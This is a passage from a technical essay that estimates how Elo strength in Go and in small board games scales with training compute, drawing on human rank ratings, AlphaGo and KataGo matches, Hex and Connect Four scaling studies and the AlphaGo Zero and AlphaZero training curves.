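| 20 kyu to 1 dan | 1,190 | 1,000–2,400 | 1,930 | Cieply's fit; high end from the original formula |
| 1 dan to 5 dan (strong amateur) | 490 | 400–780 | 2,420 | Cieply's fit; high end from the original formula |
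| 5 dan to ordinary professional | 810 | 630–990 | 3,240 | Cieply's fit to 7 dan, then Go Ratings |
| Ordinary professional to number one | 630 | 450–920 | 3,870 | Go Ratings |

The ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. The last range mostly reflects doubt about which professionals count as ordinary. A professional rated 3,415 is 456 points below Shin, and one rated 2,953 is 918 points below him.

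These estimates put about 3,500 Elo between 30 kyu and Shin, the world number one. About 1,520 of that lies between 30 kyu and 1 dan, and about 1,940 between 1 dan and Shin. Using the original European formula for the amateur ranks would raise the total to about 5,500, with most of the increase in the kyu grades. The gap between a beginner and a strong amateur is therefore much less certain than the gap between a strong amateur and the top professional.

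Labelle guesses that top professionals are about 10 dan on the amateur scale, so the two methods can also be compared at that level. Cieply's fit puts 10 dan 843 Elo above 7 dan, while the Go Ratings figures put Shin 1,097 Elo above 7 dan. The difference is about 250 Elo, at a level where one rank is worth several hundred.

### AlphaGo's matches as anchors

Placing programs and people on the same Elo scale requires games between them. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858, and all three had beaten human professionals. Those matches determine human ratings much less precisely than the four-digit figures imply.

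AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in all five formal games in October 2015. An equal opponent would lose all five one time in 32, so Fan Hui's rating was probably below the program's 3,144, but a clean sweep can't show how far below. A rating below 3,144 is unremarkable for a professional, since the table puts an ordinary one at 3,240.

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. An 80% score corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo, which would put Lee near 3,500, but five games are too few for a precise estimate. An equally strong player would lose by 4–1 or worse about 19% of the time, and a 95% interval for the program's lead runs from about −160 to +920. The match also isn't an independent check on AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 rating, because DeepMind used human matches to set its Elo scale.

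The strongest of the three pieces of evidence is AlphaGo Master's record of 60 wins in 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017. A program 500 Elo ahead of its opponents would win all 60 about 4% of the time, while one 1,000 Elo ahead would do so 83% of the time. The result therefore suggests that Master's lead was at least about 500 Elo, but it sets no upper limit. Master's rating of 4,858 is 987 above Shin's 2025 rating, which is consistent with the 60 wins. However, Master's rating comes from games between programs, and if such games exaggerate differences in strength, we couldn't tell from the 60 wins.

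Master also beat Ke Jie, then the world number one (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that this match, three games in May 2017, doesn't prove that Master was the better player. She draws a firmer conclusion about AlphaGo Zero, which later beat Master in 89 games out of 100. If Master would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half of its games against him. This assumes that results carry over from one opponent to the next, but the 11% condition is so weak that the conclusion is hard to doubt.

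Different time limits make human and program ratings harder to compare. Silver and colleagues rated the programs at 5 seconds a move, whereas the match with Lee Sedol gave each side two hours. A person with two hours can check a dangerous fight several times but will miss things in a quick online game. The European Go Federation doesn't count games with less than 30 minutes a player, because the results are less consistent, and it gives its shortest accepted games half the weight of full-length ones. Human ratings from slow games therefore probably overstate how well the same people would do at Master's online speeds, and some of Master's 60–0 margin may have been due to the short time limits.

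### Shin against KataGo

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports the newest anchor, a July 2026 match in which Shin beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. By the half-stone rule, an even score at that handicap would mean KataGo is 1.5 stones stronger than Shin. The AI evaluation before the third game gave a similar figure, putting Shin's head start at 18.5 points, or 1.3 stones.

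This anchor is unreliable because estimates of the Elo value of a stone differ widely. Labelle estimates about 300 Elo per stone for professionals by extrapolating from the effect of changing komi by one point, which would make 1.5 stones worth about 450 Elo. Cieply's fit, starting from 10 dan, gives about 840 Elo for the same 1.5 stones. Having only three games adds another very large error.

The match was also an unusual test of KataGo. Shin had studied the program for months, and he said it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is a weakness when KataGo gives a handicap, but it hardly matters in an even game that the program leads from the opening. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that Shin's estimated winning chances passed 99% in the first game before he made a mistake and lost. Such estimates evidently don't account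 for how often a human makes mistakes against KataGo.

Shin wouldn't claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and he said beforehand that nobody can currently win an even game against it. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. The result makes six look far too many, but it doesn't determine KataGo's Elo rating to within several hundred points. Placing a particular checkpoint on the scale also requires knowing which network played and how many visits it had.

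### How far down random play lies

Self-play agents start from random play, well below anyone on the human ladder. Two obvious ways to estimate the gap give very different answers.

One way to estimate the level of random play is to continue the ranks downwards. gennan estimated from the European data that a point of komi is worth as little as 1 Elo around 50 kyu, which makes a 14-point rank about 14 Elo wide. Cieply's fit puts 50 kyu only about 470 Elo below 30 kyu. If random play were at that level, it would beat a 30-kyu beginner about one game in 16. This is hard to believe, because a random player fills in its own territory and leaves its stones to be captured. Handicaps can't measure the gap directly either, because at 14 points each, 26 stones are worth more than the board's 361 points.

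The other way is to chain together many programs of increasing strength, starting from one that plays randomly. Leela Zero's self-play scale does this, with random play set at zero, and gennan reported that the program had reached about 16,000 in 2020. AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185, is about 4,800 above the 30-kyu beginner in the table. If Leela Zero was roughly as strong as AlphaGo Zero, a beginner would be about 11,000 Elo above random play. But moha objected that a self-play rating can keep climbing long after the program has stopped improving, and every overstated gap between programs in the chain adds to the total.

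If a beginner played 1,000 games against a random player and won them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the gap is at least about 1,000 Elo. Raising that bound by each further 400 points would take ten times as many games. The gap also depends on which random player is used. A program that picks any legal move at random is probably weaker than one that never fills its own eyes (the enclosed points that keep a group alive). AlphaGo Zero's untrained network plays with a search that can reach some actual game results near the end of a game, so it may already play better than chance.

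The gap between random play and a 30-kyu beginner could defensibly be put anywhere from about 1,000 to 10,000 Elo. Dividing such an uncertain figure by the Elo gained per doubling would give a meaningless number of doublings, so the compute needed to reach beginner strength has to come from the point in training where an agent starts to play like a beginner.

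## What controlled studies on small games found

Training a program for full-size Go costs so much that research groups do it only a few times. On small boards, a researcher can train hundreds of agents with different network sizes and training lengths, and compare the best of them with perfect play. Such studies have found gains of about 45 to 153 Elo per doubling of training compute.

### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose it because the rules are simple enough to run quickly on a GPU and work on a board of any size. He trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved about 2,800 checkpoints during training, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. Each checkpoint played 1,024 games against every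 other checkpoint for the same board size, half as black and half as white. The search examined 64 positions per move in both training and the rating games.

Jones used MoHex, an older Hex program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the zero of the Elo scale at perfect play. His best agents won half their games against it.

For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any agent had reached at each level of training compute. This is the compute frontier. He then fitted all seven frontiers with one formula, in which $n$ is the length of the board's side and $C$ is training compute in FLOP:

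$$r(n, C) = \min\bigl(0,\ \max(570 - 270\,n,\ \ 510\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400)\bigr)$$

In the formula, the rating stays at the level of random play, $570 - 270n$, when compute is very low. It then rises by 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or about 153 per doubling, until it levels off at zero, the rating of perfect play.

On the 9×9 board, random play is at $570 - 2{,}430 = -1{,}860$. The sloping line leaves that level when $510\log_{10} C = 6{,}410$, which is about 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP, and reaches zero when $510\log_{10} C = 8{,}270$, at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The second figure is about 4,400 times the first, so an agent needs about 12 doublings to go from random play to perfect play. The same calculation for other boards gives:

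| Board | Random to perfect play (Elo) | Compute where improvement starts (FLOP) | Compute for perfect play (FLOP) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| 5×5 | 780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 5.1 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 12.1 |

Jones rounded the parameters to two significant figures, which leaves the FLOP columns uncertain by a factor of about two. The number of doublings is much less uncertain, and for 9×9 rounding can only move it between about 11.7 and 12.6. A second fit, which rated every agent against a single strong one, has a steeper slope of 600 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, but it also puts random play lower, at −2,150, so the count is still about 12.

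Two of the results in Jones's text don't match these parameters. He writes that with each step up in board size, the compute needed for any improvement over random play rises fourfold and the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 Elo. The parameters give a factor of $10^{160/510}$, or about 2.1, for the compute and an increase of 270 Elo for the distance. His other two results, a slope of about 500 and a sevenfold rise in the compute for perfect play, do match.

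The parameters are probably right and the text wrong. The figures in the text also contradict each other. If the compute at which improvement starts grew by a factor of 4 per step and the compute needed for perfect play by a factor of 7, a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute would widen the distance by only $500\log_{10}(7/4)$, or about 120 Elo per step, not 500. At 500 Elo per step, the 9×9 distance would be 3,000 Elo more than the 3×3 one, but Jones separately puts the whole 9×9 distance at about 2,000 Elo, close to the 1,860 from the parameters.

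The slope may not be constant between the two plateaus. Jones also tried a smooth S-shaped curve, which fitted the frontiers equally well, but he preferred the straight version because its parameters are easier to interpret. On an S-shaped curve, an agent would gain more than 153 Elo per doubling in the middle and less near either end, so 153 is best read as an average over the whole range between the plateaus.

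The frontiers for different boards closely resemble one another. Jones fitted the formula to only the smallest boards and used it to predict the frontiers for larger ones. The prediction error fell exponentially as he added boards to the fit. He also found no jumps in performance, which might have occurred if an agent had suddenly discovered a key idea.

### Single runs and the compute frontier

During a single training run, an agent's rating follows an S-shaped curve rather than the frontier. It stays near random play for a while, climbs, and then plateaus at a level that depends on the network's size.

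Small networks use little compute per game, so their Elo starts to rise early in training but soon levels off. Larger networks use more compute per game, so their Elo starts to rise later but reaches a higher level. The frontier consists of the best agent at each level of compute, so it passes from one network size to the next and touches each run's curve partway up. The frontier can therefore be a straight line even though each run's curve is S-shaped. It flattens only at low compute, where every network plays randomly, and at high compute, where play is perfect.

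This affects any slope measured from one run. A run is below the frontier until it reaches it, so up to that point it gains more Elo per doubling, on average, than the frontier does. After that, it gains less. A slope measured from the early climb of one Hex agent would therefore overestimate the value of extra compute, while a slope measured from its last few doublings might make it look as if compute had stopped helping, when a larger network would have kept improving.

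The difference also matters for budgeting, because a developer who keeps training the same network follows that network's S-curve, while moving along the frontier requires choosing a new network size for each budget.

### The random-number model

Jones's toy model, in which the highest random number wins, gives two wins in three to a player with twice as many draws. The same reasoning works for any numbers of draws, as long as they all come from one continuous distribution, so that ties have zero probability. If one player draws $k$ numbers and the other draws $m$, the first wins with probability

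$$P = \frac{k}{k + m}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the number of draws as the strength. The rating difference is

$$d = 400\log_{10}\frac{k}{m}$$

which is exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase, or 120 per doubling. The distribution drops out of the calculation, and so does the absolute number of draws. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the same result for an AI system that attempts a problem many times and keeps its best answer, and they use the 400-point slope as a yardstick for coding agents.

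Jones suggested a toy model in which a Hex agent might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent that picks the better strategy wins. He called the model's match with his data serendipity, and the match isn't very close. In the model, an agent needs twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of their games, but at the fitted rate of 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, it needs only 1.7 times as much. Over the 12 doublings on the 9×9 board, the model gives about 1,460 Elo, 400 less than the fitted gain.

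A steeper slope requires better draws as well as more of them. Suppose that one draw by a player with compute $C$ is as good as the best of $C^{\beta}$ ordinary draws. The player then has the equivalent of $C \times C^{\beta} = C^{1+\beta}$ ordinary draws, and the scaling exponent is $1 + \beta$. The slope measured in Hex corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.28. Each doubling of compute would then double the number of strategies drawn and make each one as good as the best of about 1.2 strategies drawn before the doubling.

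Slopes below 120 would mean that some draws are wasted, for example because they repeat earlier ones. Liu and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which each player picks one approach at random and then draws only variations on it, whose scores are normally distributed. With enough draws on both sides, the player with the better approach wins almost regardless of who drew more, so a player with ten times the budget wins only half the time.

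But because $\beta$ can take any value, the model can match any straight line, so its good fit to Hex isn't evidence that agents work this way. The model also has no ceiling, because a continuous distribution never produces the same best number twice. But Hex has a perfect strategy, and once both agents have found it, more compute gives neither an advantage.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros ran a similar study on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into seven columns and try to get four in a line. In Pentago, players try to get five marbles in a line on a 6×6 board, and on each turn they place a marble and then rotate one of the board's four quadrants by 90 degrees. A Pentago player can have up to 288 possible moves, compared with at most 7 in Connect Four.

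Neumann and Gros used the AlphaZero program in OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source collection of games and learning algorithms. All networks had the same depth, with layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, and trained for 10,000 steps. They repeated each run with six random seeds and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

In both games, Elo along the compute frontier rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same scaling exponent, 0.55. This is 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, or about 66 per doubling, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute should score about 59%. The slope was almost the same when Neumann and Gros averaged the six seeds instead of taking the best agents, so lucky runs alone don't explain it.

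They also explain the slope in terms of network size. Among agents trained for the full 10,000 steps, strength grew with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{0.88}$ in Connect Four, or about 106 Elo for each doubling in size. Substituting the growth of the best network size along the frontier, $C^{0.62}$, gives

$$\gamma \propto N^{0.88} \propto \left(C^{0.62}\right)^{0.88} \approx C^{0.55}$$

Neumann and Gros calculated the 0.62 by dividing 0.55 by 0.88, so the equation holds automatically. Network size does test the prediction, and the networks on the frontier had the predicted sizes with only a constant to fit.

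Agents kept improving well after they reached the frontier, so the strongest agent for a fixed training budget is a larger network whose training stops long before its rating levels off. However, every agent ran 300 simulations per move, so larger networks also used more compute in play, which accounts for part of the 66 Elo per doubling. Jones's fixed search of 64 positions has the same effect in Hex.

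The Connect Four agents followed the line until they were within about 10 Elo of a perfect solver, and Neumann and Gros excluded agents beyond that point from their fit of strength against size. Including them would have lowered the measured slope, since no amount of compute can improve on perfect play. Pentago had no equally convenient opponent, so Neumann and Gros built one from their best agent. They gave it ten times the usual search and used a 4-terabyte database of solved positions to make it play the first 17 moves perfectly. The largest agents came close to its level, and their ratings flattened there too.

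The weakest Connect Four agent with a measurable score against the solver was almost 1,200 Elo below it. At 66 Elo per doubling, closing that gap would take about 18 doublings, compared with 12 for the 1,860 Elo in 9×9 Hex. The 1,200 Elo figure is rough because an agent that weak beats the solver only about once in 1,000 games, and some agents never beat it. Neither study rated human players, so there is no way to tell how many of these doublings would cover the range of human skill.

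### Why Hex is steeper

The table compares the measured slopes. The last two rows come from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), in which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents on two single-player video games. They turned these games into contests by giving two agents the same level and awarding the win to the one with the higher score.

| Game | Elo per tenfold | Elo per doubling | Scaling exponent | Expected score with 2× the compute |
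|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 153 | 1.28 | 71% |
| Random-number model | 400 | 120 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Pentago | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Oware | 148 | 45 | 0.37 | 56% |
| Starpilot (one player) | 241 | 73 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax (one player) | 224 | 67 | 0.56 | 60% |

Neumann and Gros noticed that the slope for Hex was more than twice as steep as the slopes for their own games. They wrote that the reason was unclear, but suggested it could be the type of game or that Jones varied the depth of his networks as well as the width.

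Game complexity doesn't look like the cause. One slope fits Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and Pentago has the same slope as Connect Four despite offering up to 40 times as many moves.

Draws could account for some of the difference. Hex can't end in a draw, while the other two games can. A draw moves the expected score towards one half, which makes the rating gap between two agents look smaller than it would in a game that always has a winner.

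Tuning is another possible explanation. Jones adapted AlphaZero to small networks by using much larger training batches and modifying the search so that it needs fewer simulations and relies far less on the network's initial move probabilities. Neumann and Gros deliberately kept OpenSpiel's example settings almost unchanged. Better settings would not change the slope if they saved the same fraction of compute at every scale. But if the default settings suit small networks better than large ones, large networks will underperform and the slope will be too low. Neumann and Gros acknowledge this possibility and point out that researchers had to correct the first scaling exponents for language models after improving the training schedule.

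Two studies by Neumann and Gros suggest that training settings can greatly change the measured exponents. The earlier one, *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for only 2,000 steps and found that strength grew with network size $N$ as $N^{0.35}$ in Connect Four and $N^{0.65}$ in Pentago. The later study trained for 10,000 steps and changed how randomly the Connect Four agents chose their moves in training, and the exponents became 0.88 and 0.87. These exponents are for network size rather than compute, but the compute slope could be just as sensitive to training settings.

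The measured slope also depends on how randomly agents choose moves in the rating games. Neumann and Gros added some randomness because two agents that always played their top-ranked moves would repeat the same game. Their later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, reports that Connect Four strength rises more steeply with network size when agents choose less randomly, even at settings where the randomness doesn't make an agent more likely to blunder in any given position. Two studies with different rules for choosing moves could therefore measure different slopes for equally good agents.

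The video-game results are weak evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate at several compute budgets and extrapolated those settings to larger budgets, and their agents still gained about 70 Elo per doubling. But these agents trained without opponents and used no tree search, so the similarity to Connect Four may be a coincidence.

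My best guess is that the difference comes from both the game and the set-up, but the published experiments can't separate the two because they change the game, network, search and settings all at once. Training Hex and Connect Four agents with the same program would test this directly. Until someone does that, 66 and 153 Elo per doubling are better treated as two examples of self-play results than as fixed properties of the games.

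### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and Checkers, agents got steadily stronger as their networks grew, up to a point, and then got weaker. Neumann and Gros first reported this decline in 2022 in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds around twelve pits. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* describes the same pattern in Checkers.

The large networks must have failed to learn something that smaller ones learned. Perfect play can't explain the decline, because an agent that played perfectly would not get worse, and Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings than any in the original group.

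The suspected cause is how often each position appears in training. In an idealised game with $k$ moves at every turn, there are $k^d$ possible positions after $d$ moves, and a random player reaches each of them with probability $1/k^d$. If we rank positions from most to least common, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* finds a similar pattern in self-play games, where frequency is inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between about 0.75 and 1.05.

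In Connect Four, the network predicts outcomes most accurately for openings, which are the most common positions, even though they are the hardest to solve by calculation. This may be because networks learn positions roughly in order of frequency, with larger networks learning more of the rare ones.

Oware and Checkers produce a different list of positions when ranked by frequency. Players remove pieces as the game goes on, so many games end in one of a small number of nearly empty positions. These endings are almost as common as the openings. In Oware, they make up more than 80% of positions beyond a rank somewhere between 100 and 200.

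The largest Oware networks predicted endgames with nearly empty boards better than smaller networks did, but they were worse at openings. Checkpoints from the largest network show that its opening predictions improved early in training and later got worse. The loss in the opening hurts play more than the endgame gain helps, because search can usually solve a nearly empty board without the network's help but depends on the network in the opening.

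The proposed explanation is that the correct value of an opening keeps changing as the agents improve, while the value of an ending stays fixed. A large network that has memorised thousands of endings can keep its average error low without relearning the openings. But removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem in Oware, which counts against this explanation. The evidence from Checkers is harder to interpret because endings come to dominate the list more gradually.

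Neumann and Gros had offered a different explanation in 2022. Their Oware networks received the board as seed counts instead of zeros and ones, and large networks had failed in the same way on a toy problem with non-binary inputs. They fixed the failure on the toy problem by restoring AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network must beat the current one before it generates training games, which OpenSpiel's version of AlphaZero had left out. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent that had begun to forget its openings could lose to the previous network and so be kept from generating the next batch of games.

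The failed Oware networks are easy to miss on a plot of strength against compute, because the frontier includes only the best agent at each budget. The remaining agents still form a straight line over several orders of magnitude, with an exponent of 0.37. The true exponent for well-trained networks is probably higher, because the large networks that should have extended the line are missing.

Go is less likely to have this problem. Its games usually end with many stones on the board, in one of an enormous number of possible positions, so endings don't repeat in the same way. Other training problems can still stop a larger network from helping. Zheng and colleagues found that the best network size in Craftax generally rose with compute, but not steadily. They argue that researchers shouldn't expect a scaling law in every environment.

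*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives a recent example from chess, a larger game. The project successfully moved from a small network to a medium one during training, but an even larger network only matched the medium one in a limited test, so the final program kept the medium size. In an earlier run, the training system had switched to a larger network because its training loss was lower. That network was about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced.

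## Reading the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero curves

The evidence for full-size Go comes from a few large training runs. DeepMind published Go curves for two AlphaGo Zero runs and one AlphaZero run, and *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the Facebook run that tried to reproduce them. Each run kept the same network size throughout, so its curve shows the progress of a single agent rather than a compute frontier. In Hex, single-agent curves were S-shaped.

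AlphaGo Zero's shorter run trained a 20-block network for 3 days on 4.9 million games, and its longer run trained a 40-block network for 40 days on 29 million. The paper shows both curves only as charts with a linear time axis. The slopes below come from milestones and match results in the paper's text, except for one value read off a chart and marked as such.

### The three-day run on a logarithmic axis

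The table puts the paper's milestones on a logarithmic scale, assuming that the program used the same amount of compute every hour.

| Hour | Milestone | Doublings since hour 3 | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy for captures, like a human beginner | 0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | Prefers a weak corner move | 1.7 | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| 19 | Shows the fundamentals of life-and-death, influence and territory | 2.7 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
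| 24 | Has overtaken a network trained on human games | 3.0 | 8.3 × 10²¹ |
| 36 | Passes AlphaGo Lee | 3.6 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 47 | Most often plays a corner sequence common among professionals | 4.0 | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 72 | Run ends | 4.6 | 2.5 × 10²² |

Hour 36 is halfway along the paper's linear axis but almost four-fifths of the way along a logarithmic axis that starts at hour 3. Training time less than doubled between the game that showed the fundamentals, at hour 19, and hour 36, when the program was stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol.

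These doublings assume constant compute, which is hard to check directly because the paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the self-play games. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that the three days contained about 8 years of thinking time, or roughly 1,000 searches running in parallel. With 200 moves per game, the figures would be about 12 years and 1,500 searches. Both estimates are averages over the whole run, so they can't show whether the rate was steady.

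The number of games per hour probably did change. An untrained network has no sound basis for resigning, so early games may have run much longer, up to the limit of 722 moves. That wouldn't change the compute per hour if the chips were always busy.

The figures in the AlphaZero preprint indirectly suggest that training ran at a steady rate. Silver and colleagues report that the Go run reached 165,000 training steps after 8 hours and finished 700,000 steps in 34 hours, which is about 20,600 steps per hour in both cases. In chess, the rate was 75,000 steps per hour over the first 4 hours and 78,000 over the full 9. However, if the team calculated the earlier times from the step counts, the agreement is not evidence of a steady rate.

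An error in the assumed training speed would matter most in the first few hours. If AlphaGo Zero ran at half speed until hour 3 and at full speed afterwards, hours 3 to 36 would contain 4.5 doublings instead of 3.6. If it ran at double speed until hour 3, they would contain 2.7. In either case, hours 36 to 72 would still contain one doubling, give or take about a tenth.

### Slopes for AlphaGo Zero

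| Segment | Doublings | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 to hour 36 | 3.6 | 2,760–3,330 | 770–930 |
| Hour 36 to hour 72 | 1.0 | at least about 50 | at least about 50 |
| End of 3-day run to end of 40-day run | 3.6 | up to about 850 | up to about 235 |

The first row assumes that the hour-3 player is between 30 and 20 kyu, or about 410 to 740 on the scale used earlier for human ranks. The row's upper end is AlphaGo Lee's rating, which was 3,739 in DeepMind's tournament but is nearer 3,500 on the chart of the 40-day run that Silver and Hassabis published. The 3,500 figure is read off the chart, so the difference may only be reading error.

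Even the low end of this range is five times the slope Jones found in Hex. The starting rating is a weak estimate, though, because AlphaGo Zero didn't learn Go in the order people do. Silver and colleagues found that it understood ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. A program that resembles a beginner in one game may therefore be well above or below a human beginner's rating. An error of 500 Elo at hour 3 would change the slope by about 140 Elo per doubling.

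For the second row, the best evidence is the 100–0 match against AlphaGo Lee at hour 72. A player with a 600 Elo lead wins about 97% of games and has only about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row, so AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably at least 600 Elo. It had matched AlphaGo Lee at hour 36, so the last doubling would seem to be worth 600 Elo or more.

But AlphaGo Zero had only 0.4 seconds per move on the curve, 3.6 doublings less than the 5 seconds used for AlphaGo Lee's rating, while both programs had two hours in the match. At 150 Elo per doubling, that difference in thinking time is worth about 550 Elo, which would leave only about 50 of the 600 for training. Training may have contributed much more, because a 100–0 score sets no upper limit on the lead.

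The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network's weights, also fell during this segment. AlphaGo Zero's schedule cut it tenfold after 400,000 steps and again after 600,000, at about hours 41 and 62. The program passed AlphaGo Lee at hour 36, before either cut, so any gain after that combines the effects of more compute and a lower learning rate.

The third row compares the endpoints of the two runs, which differ by a factor of about 12 in estimated compute. The 40-day program had a rating of 5,185. The paper gives no tournament rating for the 3-day program, but a lead of at least 600 Elo over AlphaGo Lee puts it at about 4,340 or higher. The longer run therefore gained at most about 850 Elo, or 235 per doubling. A common correction for perfect scores adds half a win to each side, which turns the 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee into a lead of about 920 Elo.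 The gain would then be about 525 Elo, or 145 per doubling, close to the Hex slope.

Both figures assume that AlphaGo Lee benefits as much from long games as AlphaGo Zero does. If it benefits less, the match overstates the 3-day program's rating in 5-second games, and the true gain is larger. Besides more compute, the longer run had the advantages of search settings that DeepMind re-tuned using the shorter run's network and a search that could reuse evaluations of positions it had already reached by another order of moves.

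A network's accuracy at predicting human games can't be used to estimate the missing ratings. The 20-block network predicted 49.0% of moves in a set of professional games and the 40-block network 51.3%, and their errors in predicting the winner were almost the same. The network trained on human games predicted more moves than either, at 54.3%, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

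### AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training, compared with 36 hours for AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues call this a remarkable speedup, but they describe the 8 hours as the time AlphaZero took to match the three-day AlphaGo Zero, while the AlphaZero preprint gives it as the time to pass AlphaGo Lee. They also warn that DeepMind never disclosed the hardware AlphaGo Zero used for self-play. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games.

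The difference disappears when we count the two programs' simulations. AlphaZero played 30 games per training step, or about 5 million games in 165,000 steps, at 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.45 million games by hour 36, at 1,600 simulations per move. If games were equally long, the total numbers of simulations agree to within about 1%. The networks were also the same size, so both programs needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to pass AlphaGo Lee. The close agreement is partly luck, since the times are rounded and AlphaZero had 1 second per move in its rating games, while AlphaGo Zero had 0.4.

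Tian and colleagues trained small 5-block networks for 12 hours each with AlphaGo Zero's method and AlphaZero's method. The network trained with AlphaZero's method beat the other 100–0. They suspect this is because AlphaZero's method doesn't have to wait for each new network to pass a test, so it can play more games on the same hardware. That would be an advantage per hour of training, and the two methods could still need equal compute to reach the same strength.

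The preprint also states that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee. This is roughly right in hours, since 40 days is 120 times AlphaZero's 8 hours, but the 40-day run used only about 24 times as much compute in estimated FLOP.

The fully trained AlphaZero beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a lead of 70 Elo (95% interval about 0 to 145) for roughly 1.1 more doublings of compute. That is about 64 Elo per doubling, which probably understates the gain from the extra compute because AlphaGo Zero had used Go's symmetry to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero gave this up so that the same program could learn chess and shogi.

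For each game, the preprint reports when AlphaZero passed an established program, and match results show how far ahead it finished. Dividing the final Elo lead by the number of compute doublings between that point and the end of training gives a rough slope for the later part of each run.

| Game | Program passed | Steps when passed | Doublings left in the run | Final lead (Elo) | Elo per doubling |
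|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 300,000 | 1.2 | 100 | 82 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 110,000 | 2.7 | 400 | 150 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 2.1 | at least about 670 | at least about 320 |

The chess lead comes from 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi lead from 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. The preprint includes no match between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Lee, so the Go figure adds AlphaZero's 70 Elo lead over the 3-day AlphaGo Zero to the 3-day AlphaGo Zero's lead of at least 600 over AlphaGo Lee.

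These slopes probably overstate the gain from training. AlphaZero overtook the other programs in games at 1 second per move, but the final matches allowed much more time. The preprint reports that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did, so some of its final lead came from the longer search. In chess, however, frequent draws lower the slope.

DeepMind's accounts differ on how long AlphaZero trained for Go. The preprint gives 34 hours, while *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go*, a later summary, gives approximately 13 days. The times for chess and shogi are the same in both. On the same hardware, 13 days would be about nine times the compute, or 3.2 more doublings. The 8-hour milestone for passing AlphaGo Lee comes from the 34-hour run, so combining it with the 13-day figure would give 5.3 doublings after that point instead of 2.1.

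### ELF OpenGo as a replication

Tian and colleagues used the same network size and 1,600 simulations per move as AlphaGo Zero's shorter, 3-day run. Their run took 16 days on 2,000 GPUs and produced about 20 million games, roughly four times as many as AlphaGo Zero's. That is about two more doublings of compute, without adjusting for reused evaluations.

"ELF OpenGo: An Analysis and Open Reimplementation of AlphaZero" compared checkpoints with an earlier prototype. That prototype had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. It had 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations, and the humans had no time limit. A 20–0 score suggests a lead of at least about 320 Elo.

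The ELF team reports that its main run became superhuman after 9 days, or about 11 million games if they were played at a steady rate. AlphaGo Zero had passed AlphaGo Lee after about 2.5 million games. This doesn't show that ELF learned more slowly, because its prototype may have been much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The compute such a program needs also depends on more than the game itself, since Wu's KataGo later learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF.

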